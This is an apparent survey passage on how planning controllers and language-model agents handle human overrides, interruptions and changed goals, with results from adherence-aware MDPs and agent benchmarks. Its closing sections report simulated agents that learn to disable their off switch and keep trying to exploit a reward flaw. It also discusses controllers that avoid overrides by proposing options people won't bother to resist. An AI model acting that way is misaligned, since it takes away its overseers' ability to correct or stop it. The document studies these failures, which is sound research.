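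It also made the agent's behaviour harder to predict. Because the scheduler could recover from failures, it took more risks. With early failures, the schedules it chose after contingency analysis needed replanning 72 times in 200 runs, while the standard ones never did. A client who dislikes replanning can ask for certainty instead. In another test, a schedule for a client who put certainty first needed replanning 1.2 times per run on average, compared with 2.1 for a client who cared only about quality and speed. The more certain schedule had a lower expected quality.

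Wagner and colleagues also simulated an agent that reran the scheduler after every step, even when nothing had failed. It did one to five percentage points better than contingency analysis, but they thought it required far too much computation for a real system. Agents built on language models now routinely do something similar.

### When the analyst changes the goal

In all these examples, the client wants the same thing throughout. Redirection usually forces the controller to replan because it changes the problem that the solver solved.

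Sometimes only the reward changes, as when the analyst in the ten-hour example cares only about the transcripts. The actions, durations and probabilities are still correct, so the solver can run again with new rewards. It may produce the same policy, as it would if every reward doubled, but the controller has to recalculate at least some of the values to check.

A new hypothesis can also change the state space. If an analyst stops asking where the freighter was in March and asks who owns it, the agent needs to search company registers, but it may have no action for doing so. The states have no place to record what the agent has learned about ownership, and the model has no figures for how long a register search takes. A person or program has to extend the model before any solver can plan with it.

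A designer who can list the possible goals in advance can include the current goal in the state and compute a policy for each one. When an analyst redirects the agent to another of those goals, the agent looks up the policy for it. This suits an agent with a fixed set of questions, but it won't help much with a hypothesis the analyst thinks of only after seeing the agent's findings.

The new plan also has to start from what the agent has already done. Planning researchers have long studied plan repair, where the world departs from the plan but the goal stays the same. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that a change of goal is a separate problem, and that the agent's response is limited mainly by how much of its work it can undo. They sort actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing outside the agent, and creating a file is exactly reversible. A sent email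 can't be undone, but the agent can send a correction. A settled payment may be impossible to undo or correct. If an action that can't be undone or corrected conflicts with the new goal, no planner can fully satisfy that goal. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for a designer to check.

Analysis agents mostly read, so there is usually little to undo when the plan changes. But a query to another agency may reveal whom the analyst is interested in, and a draft report may have reached its readers before the analyst changed the question.

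Zhai and colleagues tested several ways of responding to a change of goal. A language model used simulated tools to carry out tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Partway through, the user made a change that contradicted something the model had already done. A second model then scored the result from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
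| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Add it to the instructions and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| (Change known from the beginning) | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the conflict worked about as well as restarting and kept nearly all the earlier work, but it didn't save computing. It used about 137,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per run, against 117,000 for a restart. The test may also overstate the method's benefits. In the one run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the change arrived immediately after the conflicting step, so only one step had to be undone. Their method undoes everything after the first conflict, including steps that were still good, so a late correction could mean redoing much more work.

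The kind of change also mattered. When the user only added a requirement, carrying on scored 3.63 and going back scored 3.60. When the user narrowed the task, carrying on scored 1.92 and going back scored 2.72. An agent can often handle "look at April as well" by continuing, but "leave out everything from that source" may require it to undo conclusions it has already drawn.

### Plans written in text

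An agent built on a language model usually has no table of states or action values. It writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, and decides what to do next by reading the plan together with the conversation and the results so far. This makes it easier to redirect, because nobody has to extend a model first. If the analyst asks who owns the ship, the agent can add a step about company registers. But the new plan is not guaranteed to be the best one, and the agent cannot show the analyst a calculated estimate of how much worse an override would make the expected result.

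*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The system shows the user a plan and starts only once the user accepts it. Before accepting, the user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in a message. The researchers considered writing plans as computer programs, which could contain any number of branches, but chose a plain sequence because people find it easier to read and edit. A sequence is more predictable but covers fewer situations, so the system relies on replanning for the rest.

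Once the work begins, a coordinating model checks in every round whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense, then chooses what to do next. If it replans, it writes a new plan from the task, the steps so far and its notes on progress, and the user has to approve that plan too. The user can pause the work at any time and send a correction, which is added to the text the coordinating model reads in the next round.

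The user can also take over the browser and, for example, choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. This is a substitution, and afterward the agent must find out what state it is now in, as a controller with a stored policy would. The interface asks users to tell the agent what they changed. If a user forgets, the browser may no longer match the agent's record of events.

In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 people, ten changed part of the plan while the system was working, "with varying degrees of success". Three were disappointed that it did not adopt their changes, and one of them complained that it had "a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four wanted to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there, which the system did not allow.

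Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) does allow this. It is designed for scientists who search the research literature, and it places the plan inside the document that holds their project notes. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which a programmer runs a piece of code, looks at the result and then decides whether to change it. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the user, and a click reassigns it. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the user, it stops and waits.

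Users can change Cocoa's work in three ways. They can edit the description of a step, and if the edit is large enough to make the later steps incoherent, the system deletes those steps and writes new ones. They can edit the result of a step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers and adding some that the agent missed, and later steps then use the corrected list. They can also rerun a step, and the agent then repeats every step after it. Cocoa does not let users run steps out of order, because a later step may depend on an earlier result.

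Editing a result corrects the agent more directly than sending it a message. When a user edits the agent's list of papers, the next step receives the edited list, so the agent has no complaint to interpret. The same would be true if an analyst struck two ships off a list of suspects. If the analyst instead wrote "I don't think those two are relevant," the agent would have to work out what to change. Feng and colleagues mention a similar plan editor for data analysts.

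Most published systems for visual analysis give the user much less to interrupt. Stähle and colleagues reviewed 90 such systems, published from 2006 to 2025, and recorded whether each agent could act on its own initiative or only in response to an outside prompt. Most software agents waited for a prompt, both those that followed fixed rules and those built on generative AI, which became much more common in the last two years covered.

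Low autonomy here means that the agent waits for a prompt before it starts. A research agent that works for an hour after a single click would also count, so the finding doesn't show that the software makes few decisions. It does suggest that in many of these systems, an analyst who dislikes what the software did can ask for something else next time without having to override anything. Analysts have more need to interrupt an agent when its runs are longer.

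### Whether agents keep to a correction

Two 2026 papers with nearly identical titles measure how well language models follow a user who changes the request. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests changes made while the agent is working. Its test, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. The agent begins with an incomplete or mistaken request, and about 60 per cent of the way through the task, the user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement.

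After a requirement was added, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within thirty further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed 23 per cent. Opus completed only 13 per cent when it wasn't told about the requirement, so it did use the message. But the main comparison, with runs that never received the message, doesn't show how many tasks the same model would have completed with the full request from the start, and some of the failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks.

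An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so its final answer described the wrong journey. An analyst who saw only the acknowledgement would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In the successful run, the agent changed the form and recalculated the route.

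Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *When Users Change Their Minds*, although in their main test the user makes the changes in conversation before the model answers. They gave eight models 125 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries and similar fields, each in two forms. One form stated the final request directly, and the other reached it through a conversation in which the user replaced some requirements and withdrew others.

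Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59 per cent of the tasks in the direct form, but only 18 per cent after the conversations with the most changes. GPT-5.4 fell from 61 to 22 per cent, and all eight models lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. Few analysts would change their minds that often, but even with the fewest changes the two models solved only 34 and 38 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

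The old requirements caused this drop, and the length of the conversation explains little of it. In a control test, the user stated the final request at once and then only confirmed in each later turn that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the direct form and 0.47 for conversations of the same length with real changes.

Summarising the conversation, as many agents do to save space, did little to fix this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried two programs that do so, which scored 0.35 and 0.39, against 0.37 with no summary. A summary can easily preserve both the old requirement and its replacement. Keeping a separate, updated list of the requirements still in force raised the score to 0.47. When the researchers supplied a perfectly correct list, the score rose to 0.55, still far below the 0.78 achieved on the same tasks without the conversation.

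That last gap distinguishes language models from the controllers of 2007. Once an MDP controller has the right state and goal, an abandoned plan no longer influences it. But a language model given the correct requirements also reads the withdrawn ones earlier in its context, and they still affect what it does.

Restating the request may help. In a smaller test where a model worked with live tools, its score for partly completed tasks fell by 0.10 after a series of changes, but not if the user repeated the whole final request at the end. An analyst who has changed direction several times might do better still to start a new conversation with only the current question and the evidence they choose to keep from the agent's earlier work.

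## Planning for overrides that are expected

An analyst who has overruled the controller once may well do so again, but the policies described so far do not account for this. After each override, the controller chooses the best next step on the assumption that the analyst will not override any later steps. It can therefore recover well from every override and still begin plans that the analyst is unlikely to let it finish.

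In an invented two-step example, plan X first collects raw radar tracks for the month when the freighter may have called at the port, then matches them to the ship. The tracks are useless until the controller matches them, so X earns 40 points if the second step goes ahead and nothing for the first step alone. Plan Y runs two separate searches worth 15 points each. Under either plan, the analyst may replace the second step with a familiar keyword search, which earns 5 points.

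Let $\theta$ be the probability that the analyst lets a step go ahead. Once the first step has gone ahead, the expected totals are

$$X: \; 40\theta + 5(1-\theta) = 5 + 35\theta$$

$$Y: \; 15 + 15\theta + 5(1-\theta) = 20 + 10\theta$$

If the analyst never interferes, X is worth 40 and Y is worth 30. The two plans are level at $\theta = 0.6$, and below that the controller should recommend Y. An ordinary policy recommends X at every value of $\theta$, because the solver computed it for $\theta = 1$. The merchants who overrode their tool 71 per cent of the time had a $\theta$ of about 0.29, which would make X worth 15 points and Y worth 23. (The analyst may also divert the first step, but what happens then is the same whichever plan the controller recommended, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

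### The adherence-aware model

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet solve the general version of this problem. They assume that the person has a usual practice, which is a policy like any other, and follows the algorithm's recommendation with probability $\theta$, the adherence level. What the person actually does is then a mixture, the effective policy:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

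Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the usual practice. The designer looks for the recommendations that maximize the reward from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, which may differ from those that would be best if the person followed them all.

The model describes advice that a person carries out. It also fits a controller that acts unless the analyst steps in, as long as every override substitutes the usual practice. It does not fit redirection, which changes the rewards.

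Solving the problem takes no new algorithm. Write $b(s)$ for the person's usual action in state $s$. The designer replaces each transition probability with a mixture,

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\,P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\,P(s' \mid s,b(s)),$$

and mixes the expected rewards in the same way. The result is an ordinary MDP in which "action $a$" means "recommend $a$ and see what the person does". Any standard solver can handle it. Without discounting, its Bellman equation is

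$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl[\theta\,Q(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,Q(s,b(s))\bigr],$$

where $Q$ now allows for overrides at later steps.

The second term inside the brackets does not depend on the recommendation $a$, so the chance of an override at the present step is no reason for the controller to change its recommendation at that step. Only later overrides are a reason to change it, because they affect what each action leads to. At the last step, the controller should therefore always recommend the best action, no matter how rarely the analyst follows its recommendations. The same is true of a series of decisions that don't affect each other, such as treating patients who arrive one at a time.

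Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the best recommendations change in jumps as $\theta$ falls, like the switch from X to Y at 0.6. When $\theta$ is close enough to 1, the ordinary policy is still the best recommendation. If the algorithm makes the best recommendations for each $\theta$, the expected return never falls as adherence rises. It is also never lower than the return from usual practice, because the algorithm could always recommend usual practice.

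### What it costs to ignore adherence

An ordinary policy has no such guarantee. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which giving people the ordinary optimal policy makes their results arbitrarily worse than under their usual practice.

The proof uses a problem with five states. The person's usual route leads to a safe state that gives 1 point per period forever. The algorithm finds a detour through another state, which gives an extra 0.1 points once and then leads to the same safe state. But from that other state, the person habitually moves to one that loses 1 point per period forever. This habit did no harm before because the usual route never passed through that state.

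If each period's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, the usual route is worth 98.0 points, and the detour is worth 98.1 to someone who always follows the advice. Someone who follows it 99 per cent of the time gets 96.2, and someone who follows it 90 per cent gets 80.5. The loss grows without limit as the discount shrinks, because later periods in the bad state count for more.

The danger is smaller for an analysis agent because a search with a deadline can't lose more than the points at stake. If the same $\theta$ applies to both steps of the invented example, recommending X when Y is better loses $\theta(15 - 25\theta)$ points on average. This loss is largest at $\theta = 0.3$, where it is 2.25 points. At very low adherence the loss is small, because the analyst rarely takes the first step of either plan.

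Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated the loss for two more realistic problems: when to repair a machine that wears out, and what dose of a drug to give a patient whose health may worsen. They compared the ordinary optimal policy with the best policy for each adherence level.

| Problem | Usual practice | Ordinary policy is best when $\theta$ is at least | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
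| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 0.20 | Close to 0% |

The loss depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. If the owner repairs the machine only after it breaks down, the largest loss falls from 13.34 to 4.01 per cent. A designer therefore needs to know both how often analysts override the controller and what they do when they override it.

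These figures are calculations and involve no real people, but a study of Alibaba's warehouses, cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, provides some evidence from practice. Researchers changed the recommended box size for orders where packers were more likely than not to overrule the algorithm. Non-adherence fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. The researchers adjusted the recommendations by a rule of thumb, not by solving an MDP, so the result supports the general idea of planning for overrides more than this particular method.

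### Where a single probability misleads

The formula treats each decision to follow or override as independent of the others. Suppose instead that half of all analysts allow every step and the other half override every step. The average $\theta$ is 0.5, for which the model recommends Y. But an analyst who has allowed the first step must be in the half that allows every step, so X would earn 40 and Y only 30. An average over a whole office could therefore lead the controller to the wrong plan for almost everyone in it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove their method correct when decisions at different times are independent, and leave open the case where a random tendency persists.

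Uncertainty about $\theta$ is easier to deal with. If the designer knows only that $\theta$ lies in some range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed return. For a range of 0.5 to 0.9 in the two-step example, this means recommending Y, which is worth at least 25 points once the first step has gone ahead, against 22.5 for X. But if the analyst turns out to be cooperative, with $\theta$ at 0.9, X would have been worth 7.5 points more than Y.

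Adherence can also depend on the recommendation. Analysts may accept a search that resembles their usual one and refuse an unfamiliar one. The model still reduces to an ordinary MDP when every state and action has its own adherence level. The problem becomes much harder if people will change their practice in only a limited number of states. Even computing the worst-case outcome of a given set of recommendations is then intractable in general.

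People can depart from a plan without meaning to override it. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati, 2022) studies people who try to follow a policy but misread which state they are in, or stop to check. Two policies that would be equally good if followed exactly can then give different results. If a policy prescribes the same action in two states that people tend to confuse, the confusion does no harm and people do not need to stop and check. An analyst who skips the port records because they wrongly believe the records are finished would look in a log like one who refused the search. A lower $\theta$ would describe this analyst poorly, and a clearer display would help them more.

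### Planning when to ask: Electric Elves

A controller can hand a decision to its user instead of waiting for an override, but it must then plan for getting no answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system that managed meetings, presentations and lunch orders for their research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each user had a software agent called Friday, whose hardest regular decision was whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting.

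In the original version, Friday learned two decision trees from its user's past answers, one for what to do and one for whether to do it without asking. When the second tree said to ask, Friday waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Several bad mistakes followed:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
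- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit was the same however much harm a wrong decision could do, and Friday never considered where a series of small postponements would lead. The developers therefore had Friday plan a whole sequence in advance, which could include asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, and taking the decision back. For the sequence "ask, then decide alone at time $T$", the expected value is

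$$\int_0^T p(t)\,\bigl[q_u - W(t)\bigr]\,dt \;+\; \Bigl(1 - \int_0^T p(t)\,dt\Bigr)\bigl[q_a - W(T)\bigr]$$

The first term covers the case where the user replies in time. Here $p(t)$ is the probability density of a reply at time $t$, $q_u$ is the quality of the user's decision, and $W(t)$ is the loss from keeping everyone waiting until then. The second term covers the case where the user doesn't reply in time and the agent decides instead, and $q_a$ is the quality of the agent's decision.

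Users took an average of five minutes to reply to Friday at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, Friday scored 14.8 if it decided alone, −277 if it asked the user and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked first and later took the decision back. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive role and was away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding alone. No single sequence was best in every situation, so the developers used a Markov decision process (MDP) with 2,800 states per meeting to choose among them.

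Ten people used the system heavily for about seven months, during which it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that after the MDP replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated the bad mistakes. This is a before-and-after comparison in the developers' own group, but the earlier failures were serious enough that their disappearance is fairly convincing evidence that the MDP helped. Some users adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting.

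Users wanted some control over when Friday could act alone, so the developers let them set rules in advance. Some rules forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask the user in certain situations. The solver finds the best plan that obeys these rules. If the rules forbid every action in some state, it also avoids any earlier action that could lead there. A veto set in advance causes much less trouble than one that arrives halfway through a search, because the solver has it before computing the plan.

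Friday treated a user's answer as correct. This is risky in disaster response, where a commander may have less information about a particular fire than the software. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) added the option for the software to dispute a human decision before carrying it out. Its planner treats time as continuous because, when a deadline is short, coarse time steps can miss the last moment at which a discussion is still worthwhile. In one test, the planner left a decision with a person while more than 3.6 seconds remained, then transferred it to the software, whose decisions were quicker but worse on average.

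They then simulated a commander directing six fire engines, with 8.7 seconds left before the fires spread out of control. The software had detected a disagreement, and the commander's decision had an even chance of being the better one. Over 50 runs per condition, the planner saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the commander's decision. Its advantage shrank as discussions took longer, since fewer of them could finish in time. An analysis agent could use the same calculation to decide whether to question an override or obey it. With hours left, asking a question does almost no harm, but close to the deadline it could use up the time that the analyst's preferred search needs.

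### Overrides that depend on effort

In the adherence-aware model, the person's reasons stay hidden and look like chance. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, give the person a reason. ("Centaurs" are teams of a human and a machine that act as one.) The machine proposes an action, and the person either lets it happen or pays a cost in effort, $c$, to replace it. The person assumes that the machine will do what they want from the next step onwards. Çelikok and colleagues prove that such a person overrides action $a$ exactly when

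$$V_h(s) - Q_h(s,a) > c$$

where $V_h$ and $Q_h$ are the person's own estimates of the best achievable value and of the action's value. The left-hand side has the same form as the cost of an override in the controller's log, except that it measures what the person expects to lose by not overriding.

In this model, the controller can influence whether an override happens. In the ten-hour example, the controller values starting with the full image search (A) at 39, the transcript sample (D) at 36, and the full transcripts (C) at 28. Suppose the analyst values them at 34, 38 and 40, and overriding takes effort worth 3 points. If the controller proposes A, the analyst sees a loss of 6 compared with C, so they override and start with C, which the controller values least. If it proposes D, the analyst sees a loss of only 2 and accepts it. The controller should therefore propose D, provided the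 analyst is likely to allow A afterwards.

Çelikok and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people. In one test, a self-driving car takes its passenger to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The passenger prefers the vegan restaurant but weights a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1+\gamma t)$. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the doughnut outweighs the vegan meal when the shop is close, and the passenger takes the wheel. A detour that avoids the shop adds two steps.

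The results depended on the effort of overriding. When it was low (up to 0.2), the passenger overrode the car whenever they disagreed, and the car could not help. Between 0.21 and 0.4, the passenger overrode the car on the direct route but accepted the detour. At higher values, the passenger did not override the car even on the direct route. The car did not know the passenger's $c$ or $\gamma$ at the start, so in the middle range it tried the direct route on the first few trips and switched to the detour after the passenger overrode it.

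In another test, the simulated person believed that diagonal moves always failed, when in fact they failed one time in ten. The machine inferred the person's mistaken beliefs within about ten steps. It then did better than both the person alone and a machine that ignored the person, because it proposed diagonal moves only where the person would allow them.

Sometimes no acceptable compromise exists. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that has a good sensor for judging rocks from a distance, but its operator believes the sensor is very poor. The rover could measure each rock repeatedly until the operator was convinced, but this might take longer than driving to every rock. The same difficulty arises when an analyst distrusts a source that the controller rates highly. Further results from that source will hardly change the analyst's mind, and collecting evidence that the source is reliable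 takes time away from answering the question.

### Estimating each user's compliance

A controller that serves several analysts can estimate how often each one follows it. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, do this with a running average. After $n$ observations with an estimate $\theta_n$, the next estimate is

$$\theta_{n+1} = \frac{n\,\theta_n + y}{n+1}$$

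where $y$ is 1 if the person followed the latest recommendation and 0 if not. Their algorithm learns the action values at the same time, so it needs no model of the task in advance. They prove that it converges on the best recommendations, assuming that the person's adherence level stays constant and that the algorithm already knows the person's usual practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that this kind of learning doesn't work when the recommendation matches the usual practice, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice. A controller that has stopped expecting an analyst to follow its advice, and so recommends only what the analyst would do anyway, therefore gets no new evidence about whether the analyst would follow it. It can detect that the analyst has become more willing to listen only if it occasionally recommends something different.

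A running average also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses beta distributions, which represent a range of possible compliance rates and narrow as evidence comes in. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the average estimate after $f$ acceptances and $r$ refusals is $(f+1)/(f+r+2)$. If an analyst has allowed three steps out of eight, the estimate is 0.4, so the two-step controller should recommend Y. If the analyst has allowed ten out of twelve, the estimate is 0.79, and X is better.

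Natarajan and colleagues tested their method with people in a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. The robot can carry out a move, refuse it or make a different one, and the person can accept or oppose the intervention. Fog hides part of the lake from the person, and both sometimes mistake safe ice for slippery ice or the reverse. In two experiments, with 30 and 28 participants, people's preferences and the team's results varied with how the robot intervened. A robot that adapted to each person's compliance improved the team's performance and the person's trust and willingness to comply (all $p < 0.001$). Because the robot overrides the human first, the experiments test the estimation method more directly than they test a controller that analysts can overrule.

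The controller's own actions can also change compliance. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models each patient as having an engagement state that determines the chance of following the next recommendation. Too many demands can lower engagement, while following advice can either tire the patient or build confidence. The best recommendation today may therefore be an easy one that keeps the patient willing to follow a more important one next week. An analysis agent might likewise save its unfamiliar proposals for the searches where they matter most.

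In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) propose a more general design. They add an "interaction context" to the state of the task, which records who has the initiative, how responsive the person is likely to be, and whether the work is going normally or recovering from a problem. If the person's attention is fading, the policy can wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, taking into account how each choice will affect the person's engagement later. They state that this still reduces to an ordinary MDP. The paper leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version, so it doesn't measure how well the design works.

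All these models need data on how people respond, and more detailed models need more of it. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows a separate probability for every action the person might take, given the recommendation and the situation. This can represent a driver who accelerates a little less than the software advises, which is neither full compliance nor the driver's usual behaviour. But an analyst who uses the agent for a few dozen searches will provide far too few examples to estimate many such probabilities, and the data may support only a single adherence level.

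### Whether adjusted advice is still the controller's best judgement

Advice adjusted to what people are likely to follow may mislead them. Plan X is better for anyone who would complete it, but an analyst who sees plan Y at the top of the list will assume that Y is better. An analyst who would have completed X loses 10 points by following the recommendation. A supervisor who later reads the log will also misunderstand what the controller had calculated. The low estimate of compliance may even sustain itself, since an analyst who never sees X cannot discover that it works.

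Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reply that they aim to improve the joint results of the person and the algorithm, not to increase adherence for its own sake. The adjusted advice never does worse than usual practice if the model is right, while the unadjusted advice can do much worse. X is best if the analyst will allow the second step. If the controller has good evidence that the analyst will not, recommending X would be bad advice, so it is misleading to call X the controller's real judgement and Y a concession. Doctors face the same choice when they prescribe a simpler treatment because the patient would not keep to a more demanding one.

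This seems right about which action to choose, but it doesn't justify keeping the reasoning from the analyst. The controller could show that X is worth 40 points if the analyst allows both steps, that Y is worth 30, and that it recommends Y because the analyst has often stepped in at this stage. The analyst could then commit to both steps of X, which would make the low estimate of $\theta$ irrelevant. Both figures are easy to provide, because the solver can compute values for $\theta = 1$ as well as for the estimated $\theta$.

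The objection is stronger against a controller that exploits the effort of overriding. Çelikok and colleagues stress that their machine never forbids an option, so a person can always override it. They also cite experiments in which slightly suboptimal advice led to better results than optimal advice, because people found the optimal advice too hard to accept. Yet when the controller in the ten-hour example proposes D, the analyst goes along because they dislike D too little to resist, not because the controller has persuaded them of anything. The passenger on the way to the vegan restaurant had asked for help with eating healthily, but an analyst may not have asked for any such help.

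Such a controller is also more dangerous when its model is wrong. If the analyst has good reason to put C first, proposing A would have provoked an override that corrected the mistake, but the controller avoids the override by proposing D, and the mistake remains. A designer could limit this risk by making overrides as easy as possible, because a smaller $c$ leaves the controller fewer proposals that the analyst disagrees with but will not bother to stop.

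## What a controller learns from being overridden

A controller that estimates an analyst's compliance learns how often the analyst overrides it. If it also learns the value of its actions from experience, an override can change those value estimates, and the change depends on how the controller interprets the override.

Suppose that, in the two-step example, the analyst keeps replacing the radar matching with a keyword search. The controller might learn only that something in its surroundings sometimes replaces its choices, in which case it may come to work around the analyst. Or it might treat the override as a sign that the analyst knows or wants something the controller's model leaves out, for instance that the radar data for that month are unreliable. It then has a reason to leave the analyst's power to override in place.

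### Interruptions that distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The designers still want the robot to go out, but because it learns from its rewards, the interruptions change the task it learns and give it more reason to stay inside and sort.

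Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating action values from experience, has this property, and that a similar algorithm, Sarsa, does not. Both algorithms update an action's value using its reward plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, even if a person forced it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from its own policy.

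The guarantee holds only in the limit, after the agent has repeatedly tried every action in every state. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so in the proof the agent responds to a button press with a probability that starts below one and rises towards one. Few analysts would accept a controller that sometimes ignores them while it is learning, and an analyst who runs a few dozen searches would never get near the limit.

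### When the executed action is not the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to a much wider range of interference. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). The function gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this is the probability that the policy picks $a$, but with an analyst present it also includes the analyst's substitutions.

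Learning algorithms pursue one of several objectives, which all lead to the same policy when nobody interferes. Langlois and Everitt showed that these objectives lead to different policies when somebody interferes.

| Objective | How it values the next state | Overrides it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | By the best available action | None |
| Virtual policy value | By the action the agent's own policy would choose | None |
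| Empirical policy value | By the action actually carried out | Later ones only |
| Reward maximisation | It doesn't; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | All |

The choice between plan X (the radar tracks) and plan Y (two separate searches) shows how Bellman optimality and the empirical policy value differ. Suppose the analyst replaces plan X's second step, matching, with the keyword search half the time, and the keyword search is worth 5 points. Under Bellman optimality, the controller credits those 5 points to the keyword search, the step that ran. Its estimate for matching uses only the runs where matching went ahead, so it stays at 40, and the controller keeps choosing X however often the analyst intervenes. Under the empirical policy value, the state after collecting the tracks is worth the average of what actually follows, 22.5 points. Plan Y is worth 25 by the same measure,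 so the controller switches to Y.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in three small simulated worlds. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that uses its own policy ignored interventions, as the theory predicts. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary algorithm, which maximises total reward, adapted to them. In one world, the agents that adapted learned to disable their off switch. In another, a supervisor stopped the agent whenever it seemed likely to exploit a flaw in the reward. The two algorithms that ignored the supervisor kept trying to exploit the flaw, kept getting stopped and earned the least. Langlois and Everitt consider these two algorithms arguably the best of the four, because their attempts made the flaw obvious.

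In the third world, ignoring interference has a drawback. The agent could collect a small reward, a bottle of whisky, that made many of its later moves random. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the ones that had disabled the switch avoided it. An agent can behave well in both this world and the one with the off switch only if the designer decides which kind of interference it should learn from.

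For simple overrides, the designer can decide whether the controller learns to expect them by choosing which action to log. Q-learning ignores the override if the log records the action that ran. If the log instead records the action the controller chose, followed by whatever happened, Q-learning treats the override as part of the environment. In the example, the log would then show "matching" earning 40 points half the time and 5 points the other half, and the estimate for matching would fall to 22.5. A programmer who chose between these two formats for convenience would also be making that decision.

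A veto can also appear in the log as a penalty. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which a person blocks a dangerous action, and the agent stays where it is and receives a large negative reward. The agent has no information that a person was involved, so it learns that the action itself is bad. This works well if the person is right, but a mistaken veto teaches the agent to avoid a good action.

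Abel and colleagues give a rule that prevents such mistakes when the person's estimates of the action values are never off by more than $\beta$. The person should block the actions that they rate more than $2\beta$ below their favourite. They then never block the best action, and every action they allow is within $4\beta$ of the best. For example, an analyst whose estimates are accurate to within 3 points would veto searches that seem more than 6 points worse than their favourite, and the controller would lose at most 12 points on any single choice.

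### What a computed policy gains by ignoring the analyst

TIBOR's policy satisfies Bellman optimality for a model that contains no overrides, so it is one of the algorithms that ignore them. It doesn't prepare for overrides, but it also has no incentive to prevent them. Liu and colleagues did not mention this advantage of their design.

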